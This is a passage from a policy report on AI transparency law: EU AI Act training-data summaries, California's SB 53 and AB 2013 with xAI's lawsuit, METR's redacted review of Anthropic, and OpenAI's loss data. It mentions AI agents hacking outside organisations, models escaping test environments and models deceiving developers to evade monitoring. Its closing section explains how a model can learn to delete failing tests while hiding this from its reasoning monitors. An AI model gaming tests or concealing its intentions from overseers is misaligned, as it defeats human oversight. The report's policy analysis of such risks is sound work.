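The public summary reveals very little about how to build a capable model. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a student project and a large commercial model could both fall into it. Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that these ranges often group very different models together, while the answers about sources are more useful for telling developers apart.

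A company that builds on the imagined model could learn slightly more by combining two documents. The form would tell it that the model has more than 1 trillion weights, and the summary would tell it that the developer used more than 10 trillion tokens. With the usual six operations per weight per token, and assuming that the model uses all its weights each time:

minimum computing power = 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

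That is a third of the true figure, and even the right answer would not help anyone build the model.

A full list of websites would be more useful to competitors, but they can crawl the same web, and the mix of sources and the filtering would still be secret. It might also help attackers a little, because someone who knew which sites a developer relied on could plant text there to influence its next model.

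### Open models and systemic risk

Developers of open models don't have to prepare the files for regulators or other companies. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. They can keep the training data and code secret, so this definition is looser than a strict reading of "fully open-source" in H.R. 8094. But the licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model, so Meta's terms for very large companies would probably disqualify its Llama models, and Kimi K3's restrictive licence might disqualify that model too.

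Developers of open models must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. This is sensible because even long study of a model's weights may not reveal where its training data came from.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. Training gpt-oss-120b took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it is probably below the threshold. The Commission could designate K3.1 Pro for its hacking ability alone.

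Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act's preamble explains that openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt these models, and that protective measures may be harder to take after an open release. H.R. 8094's exemption has no such limit. The EU's approach is much better for reducing catastrophic risk because it keeps the duty to assess dangers for the models where a mistake would be worst.

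However, the Act doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model's weights. A developer that judges the risks acceptable can release the weights, and if the Commission later disagrees, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What developers have published

At first, the largest companies ignored the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards.

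Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored these against 242 questions, weighted by importance. The transparency score measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness score measures how easily people can find and understand it. Apertus, the Swiss model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered in the Phi-4 document that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

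The larger companies have since begun to publish. By early December 2026, the tracker that two of these researchers run, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked one, including gpt-oss. Some of the grades were:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
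| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

DeepSeek's low grades show that a company can release its weights and still disclose little about its training data. But a company can also comply with the law and get a mediocre grade, because the researchers count the template's optional fields as compulsory. They also can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether a detailed answer is true.

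OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a C+ means. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. It named only one dataset, Common Crawl, and did not specify which of the many versions it used. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI added an "Other" box to the template's "Yes" and "No" and described "broad partnerships". It dated its web crawling from about March 2013, almost three years before OpenAI existed, and did not explain why.

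OpenAI described types of site, such as "legal and government resources", although the template's instruction is to list web domains. OpenAI may have a defence, because the Commission's notice also describes this item as a summary in "narrative form". No developer had provided a list by August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

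That omission matters most to copyright owners, for whom the EU largely designed the summary. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the researchers found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about which sites it had crawled. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners couldn't tell which crawlers to block. The researchers concluded that most developers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations.

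The template is partly to blame. Open Future, which had proposed its own version, wanted exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it criticized the AI Office for settling for broad ranges. Exact figures would help researchers and copyright owners, but they would also help rivals, because the mix of data is one of the more valuable things a developer knows.

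None of these summaries helps much in judging catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered GPT-6 Astra's data for "quality and safety", but readers can't tell whether it removed dangerous biology, as it did for gpt-oss. The template has a field for removing illegal content but none for removing dangerous knowledge, so even a summary with every field filled in might leave out the fact about the data that matters most for safety.

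### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models, and the Commission's annotated text marks no changes to Article 53.

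The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside evaluators' access, and how they monitor models after release.

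If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion.

The threat of fines seems to have produced more summaries but not better ones. The researchers counted 39 summaries in early August and 80 in December, although some of the new summaries cover newly released models. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra summary a month after enforcement began, and it still had no list of domains. In December, the AI Office was still investigating whether companies' summaries complied. A law that required companies to publish their training methods would probably meet more resistance, because methods are worth more to competitors than a list of websites.

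### The regulators' files as a target for theft

Regulators must keep the information they receive confidential, particularly trade secrets, and protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". Even so, a foreign intelligence service might steal it. A completed documentation form would not give the thief any weights, code or data, but 400 words on a training method could be valuable. DeepSeek's main idea for training R1, for example, would fit in a paragraph. If a leading company had discovered something equally useful and kept it secret, the theft could shorten its lead, though the thief would still have to work out the settings and collect the data.

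The replies to the August requests may be more dangerous if they leak, because honest, detailed answers would help someone plan the theft of a model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models.

The rules reduce this risk. A company keeps its file until the AI Office asks for it, so the Office does not automatically collect every developer's secrets. National authorities get less precise numbers, so fewer offices hold the exact ones. A thief would also usually gain more by breaking into the company, which has the same information and the model weights. Storing files at a regulator is therefore much less risky than publishing them. The Office could reduce the risk further by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, which would be easier if the EU placed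 safety teams inside frontier laboratories, as Hungary has proposed.

### What the public can't check

A model's evaluation results, which matter most for catastrophic risk, are in the confidential file, and Article 53 does not require companies to publish them. The public therefore depends on the AI Office to read the files carefully and act on them. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

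The Office can demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. It has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. This oversight holds companies accountable, and it is better than publication for details that could help someone build or steal a dangerous model. But if the Office overlooked a danger, or dropped a case under political pressure, outsiders would have little evidence to challenge it.

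*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that even the regulator can miss important choices that developers make when testing their models. Developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Two companies could both report that a model had passed its tests even though one had stopped looking for problems much sooner. The paper proposes a public list that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare companies' safety claims while revealing almost nothing about how to build a model.

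The EU could also publish the amount of computation used to train each model, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The Act uses this figure to identify the models that need the most scrutiny, but the public can't currently see it. Rivals would gain almost nothing from the rounded figure, and outsiders could check whether a company had notified the Commission about a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

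Disclosure also depends on which models the law covers. Companies that follow the Code complete their documentation when they put a model on the EU market, which may be long after they start using it internally. In October 2026, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the Act's duties may not apply when a developer first loses control of a model.

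## California's two disclosure laws: safety policies and training data

Two California AI transparency laws took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. AB 2013 requires developers of almost any size to describe their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, and one of its arguments could weaken SB 53 too.

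### What each law requires

| | SB 53 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A summary of the training data, covering 12 topics |
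| What only the state gets | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used internally | Nothing |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law protects | None for trade secrets |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | None in the law itself; California's unfair-competition law allows $2,500 per violation |

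Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* (2025) exactly a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. These are also the main ways in which misuse or loss of control could lead to human extinction, although the law's threshold for harm is far lower.

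A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what level of ability would make it act, which safeguards it would apply, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, which AB 2013 and H.R. 8094 leave out. The company has to review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. In the EU, by contrast, evaluation results go into a confidential file.

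Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone's life is in imminent danger. Stolen weights count as an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. This is a serious gap, because a company could lose its best model to a foreign government and have no duty under SB 53 to report it until somebody was hurt. Incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Few other laws require companies to report such an early sign of losing control.

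The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 2013* (2024) covers far more developers and has little to do with catastrophe. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 topics developers must cover. They must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets and the data's purpose, types and approximate quantity. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or consumer data, whether they bought or licensed it, how and why they cleaned it, when they collected and first used it, and whether they used synthetic data.

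AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. Since fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, a student who fine-tuned a downloaded model and offered it to the public would apparently have to post a summary, though SB 53 would not apply to them.

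### What companies have published

OpenAI's AB 2013 disclosure covers all its systems together. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. The company's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives about March 2013 as the start of its web crawling. A reader can't tell whether the two dates refer to the same thing. Anthropic has also posted a disclosure. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, found both companies' disclosures high-level and general, especially OpenAI's.

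These summaries are not much use to the people most interested in them. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on one of her drawings. She might learn the name of a dataset and when it was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Someone worried about biological weapons would learn even less, because they could not tell from the phrase "public internet data" which dangerous documents were included.

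Companies had more existing material to use for SB 53, since several had been publishing safety policies voluntarily for years. OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, which it applied to gpt-oss. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. xAI published a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 December, and *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites the same document as the company's disclosure under AB 2013.

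An outsider can hold a company to such a policy only if the policy is specific. OpenAI, for example, kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss secret. SB 53 may not solve this, because a company can redact trade secrets and decides, at least at first, what counts as one. It has to describe each redaction and keep the full text for five years. That preserves the evidence for a later investigation, but it doesn't give qualified experts access to the full text, as an independent review can.

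### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its limited disclosure the next day. In its motion, the company claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the amount, and its methods of cleaning. Its lawyers use legal data as an example. Every developer may take court rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that also thinks of the Government Publishing Office could train a better model. If it had to name that source, its rivals would go and get the same data.

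The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and since 1984 the Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property. xAI makes two arguments that California's law violates this rule. The bolder one is that California is seizing the secrets outright, since a secret that everyone knows is worth nothing. The more conventional one is that the law interferes too much with their value. A court would decide this by weighing the economic damage, the public purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

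California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. Hattingh (2026) similarly argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that if xAI had invented a better way of filtering data, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won the bolder kind of claim over a trade secret. xAI's best argument is that it could not avoid the duty by staying out of California, because AB 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022 and xAI had already released Grok-1 and Grok-2 when Newsom signed it.

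On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way.

xAI is probably right that a detailed account of its data would help competitors. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything close to that. The danger depends on how much detail California eventually demands, and the law leaves this open, because its list of 12 topics is not exhaustive.

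The free-speech argument matters more for other laws. xAI says California is forcing it to speak, so the courts should apply their strictest test, which requires a compelling state interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California wants the most lenient test, which covers required disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information about a product. Bernal chose a test in between, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought the claim that no consumer could use the information "strains credulity", but he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this part of the case once there was more evidence.

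Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, supports AB 2013 and calls it "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". xAI answers that customers care how well a model works, not what went into it, and points to its own published tests for political bias and for giving wrong answers on request. That is a fair criticism of AB 2013, and also a good argument for laws like SB 53, which require companies to publish what they found when they tested a model.

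The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The ruling will concern only a temporary block on the law, so the underlying constitutional questions will remain open.

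### What a ruling could do to SB 53 and other states' laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Hattingh thinks laws about catastrophic risk are safer from legal challenge because they exempt trade secrets and because the public has a stronger interest in avoiding mass deaths than in knowing what data a chatbot was trained on. But the exemption answers only the property claim. A company could still object that publishing a safety framework is compelled speech, even if the framework contains no secrets. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's free-speech theories would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question.

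The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in California and other western states, so judges in New York and Illinois would be free to disagree. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but that if it won, the ruling would close off "a whole avenue of public transparency". The lawsuit is about training data, which matters little for catastrophic risk, but it could also deprive the public of the safety disclosures most relevant to that risk.

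The three states' safety laws are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around making developers implement and publish safety frameworks, and lists all three laws among its examples. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline would help if an incident at one company revealed a weakness that others shared. Companies will probably write a single framework to cover all the states, so the strictest requirement may become the standard in all of them.

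### How a published policy can change what a company does

Suppose a company's published framework promises not to release any model that gives novices real help with biological weapons until an outside group has tested its safeguards. A new model gives such help, the tests will take six weeks, and a rival is about to launch. Staff who object to releasing the model before the tests are finished can cite the company's own commitment. Without a published policy, managers could settle the matter privately, and those staff would have only their own opinion to offer.

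SB 53 gives that sentence legal force because the state can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework or for making a false statement about following it. Employees who report a breach to a regulator are protected from retaliation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains (the firm represents xAI against AB 2013). This matters because if the outside tests never happened, employees may be the only people who know.

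A $1 million fine is about 13 minutes' revenue for a company that makes $40 billion a year, far below the EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue. A company that cared only about the money would release the model and pay the fine. The law therefore has to rely mainly on embarrassment, worried customers and executives' reluctance to knowingly break the law.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it thought this one could not. It conceded that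 the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

Disclosure worked up to a point in this case. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's promise with its release within days, and the company had to explain itself publicly. But the group that made the accusation could not see the evidence about how autonomous the model was, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The policy's ambiguity also helped OpenAI, which gives every company a reason to write vague policies.

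Anthropic's case was different because the company changed its promise instead of allegedly breaking it. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It promised regular public risk reports instead. Because the policy was public, the change was obvious and drew a good deal of criticism, but publication did not prevent it. SB 53 would not have prevented it either, since the law allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

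A duty to follow published promises could weaken those promises. A company that faces penalties for breaking its framework may limit the legal document to what it is sure of doing and put its bolder aims in a voluntary one. Anthropic's separate compliance framework would allow this, though the company may just have wanted a document that matched the statute. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents, such as the tests a company uses and the scores at which it would act.

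A more basic objection is that describing a danger does not remove it. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and gives California no power to stop a release. A developer could publish an honest framework, report that its model was excellent at hacking, and put the weights online the same day. If the release violated the framework, the attorney general could only fine the developer afterwards. For open-weight models, then, SB 53 is useful mainly because it makes developers investigate and record a model's dangers before releasing it.

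Disclosure requirements can still make a difference. OpenAI designed its worst-case tests of gpt-oss around a threshold in its own policy, though it might have run similar tests without one. A written threshold at least makes it harder to skip such tests when a deadline is close, and disclosure gives legislators the facts they would need to write stronger rules.

The main duties in SB 53 all require developers to disclose information about danger, through the framework, risk summaries, incident reports and assessments of internal use. Nearly everything AB 2013 requires is about the data used to build a model. The main exception is the item on how and why a developer cleaned its data, which could reveal whether it had removed instructions for making biological weapons. Hattingh adds that knowing the sources can help outsiders judge whether a model had already seen the questions in its safety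 tests, or whether someone could have planted harmful text in its data. Current summaries are too vague for any of this. California could fix much of that by asking developers directly whether they filtered out dangerous knowledge and whether they checked the data for test questions. Honest answers would reveal almost nothing to a competitor about how to build the model.

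## METR's review of Anthropic: evidence shown to a reviewer and withheld from the public

SB 53 lets companies redact their safety reports, and readers have to trust that the redactions are justified. In 2026 Anthropic showed a large amount of internal data on the pace of its research to METR, the non-profit that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from the public version of METR's review. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published some of its own internal data.

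Both disclosures concerned how fast AI is improving, and METR asked in particular how much AI now speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to find out whether a model is safe before its successor arrives. A company could also develop several generations of models internally while outsiders are still studying the last one it released.

### What METR did at Anthropic

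The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The access included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

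The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's main result was an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that the score now rises 1.9 times as fast as it used to. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

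A lasting change of pace looks more likely when the unreleased models are included, each dated by METR from the day most employees could use it. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told them that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them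 about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for training runs.

### What the public could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a statement that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

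| Evidence | What METR saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores, including unreleased models | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | About 15 | Selected remarks |
| Key intermediate measures of progress | Yes | No |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Yes | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | No |
| Division of computing between capabilities and safety | No, because Anthropic dropped this check midway | No |

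Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation with the index and dispute its assumptions. They can't properly check the 80% estimate, because some of the evidence for it isn't public. They also can't check a finding that matters more for the future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises that finding as no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

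Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is the racing argument against publishing training details, and the quick spread of DeepSeek's method somewhat supports it. A law requiring companies to publish their algorithms and training methods could have exposed much of what Anthropic redacted.

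The redactions also protected the business of Anthropic, which had just filed to sell shares to the public. As with GPT-4, both motives led to the same secrecy. In Anthropic's case, however, an outsider had read the redacted material and could report that it mattered.

### The August risk report

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says the company's 186-page report rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best tests no longer distinguished between models. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added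 that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have thought that Anthropic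 was below the threshold, when the company itself wasn't sure.

Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR had also found problems in Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

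Confidential review corrected the record in both cases, but each review came out about three months after the report it covered. If Anthropic really is moving twice as fast as before, it now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of progress that companies usually keep secret. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he gave the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on:

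loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9. The four values of −ln are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.11, and their average, 0.60, is the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 1.8, so the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 1.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower loss generally means the model has learned more about how the text works, since someone who understands a program can guess its next line better.

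OpenAI measured the loss of all its models on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted one straight line to the models before February 2026 and another to those after. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, about seven times as fast. By that fit, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

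Models are not necessarily becoming useful seven times faster, because loss covers only pre-training and misses everything a model learns afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart and OpenAI greatly improved post-training and reasoning in between. Broader indexes of ability show no comparable break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap between perplexity and measures of capability, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

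In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered another explanation for the fall, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of human research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and AI need not have done much of the research. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

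These disputes are the main benefit of publication. Within days, people with no access to OpenAI had analysed the numbers, questioned them and proposed other causes. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) used the numbers as rare evidence from a closed laboratory on whether pre-training still brought gains. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic could analyse, question or use the evidence Anthropic had redacted in this way.

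Pachocki conceded that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Rivals learned from the post that large gains in pre-training were still possible and roughly when OpenAI made them, which could persuade a company to spend more on pre-training. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had given them a similar hint about reinforcement learning. But the curve doesn't show the data, the algorithms or the size of any model. Competitors also can't score their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they can't measure exactly how their models compare with OpenAI's. The public probably gained much more from the post than rivals did.

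A steep curve might still frighten a competitor into hurrying. Pachocki hoped for the opposite, and suggested that companies agree on limits on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss alone would let a company keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

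This exchange also casts some doubt on Anthropic's earlier redactions. Before Kaplan's post, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin had suspected that METR's unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures. METR had seen pre-training measurements. If Calvin was right, Anthropic published information in December that it had withheld in November. The information may have become less sensitive once OpenAI had gone first, or may never have been very sensitive.

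### Whether training rewarded the written reasoning

Some training details would help outsiders judge a model's safety while giving rivals almost nothing. One example is whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which people and monitoring software can check for signs of bad intentions.

A model in training might write "I can't fix this bug, so I'll delete the test" and then delete the test. If the developer penalises the deletion, the model learns not to delete tests, at least when the developer would notice. If the developer also penalises the sentence, the model can reduce its penalty by deleting the test without mentioning it. After enough of this training, the model's reasoning could look harmless while its behaviour stayed the same, and monitoring would miss it.

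OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss discloses that the company put no direct pressure on the reasoning of either model, partly so that developers could monitor it. OpenAI also warns developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users, because it may contain harmful or false material. DeepSeek disclosed that it had put such pressure on R1's reasoning. A bank that wanted to run one of these models as an agent and catch misbehaviour by reading its reasoning would therefore have a reason to choose gpt-oss.

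A competitor would learn very little from either disclosure. OpenAI's is one sentence long and reveals nothing about the problems used in training, the rewards or the data. At most, a competitor learns that OpenAI could produce a good model without polishing its reasoning.

The word "direct" leaves some room for doubt. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding only the answer can still change the reasoning. A developer might also accidentally let the reasoning affect a reward, or train a new model on reasoning from an older one that had learned to hide things. A law could require developers to state whether any reward depended on the reasoning, at which stages and for roughly how much of the training, and to correct the statement if they later found it was wrong. None of the laws described so far explicitly requires this. A reviewer with access to the training code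 and logs could confirm the statement, but outsiders could not do so by studying the weights.

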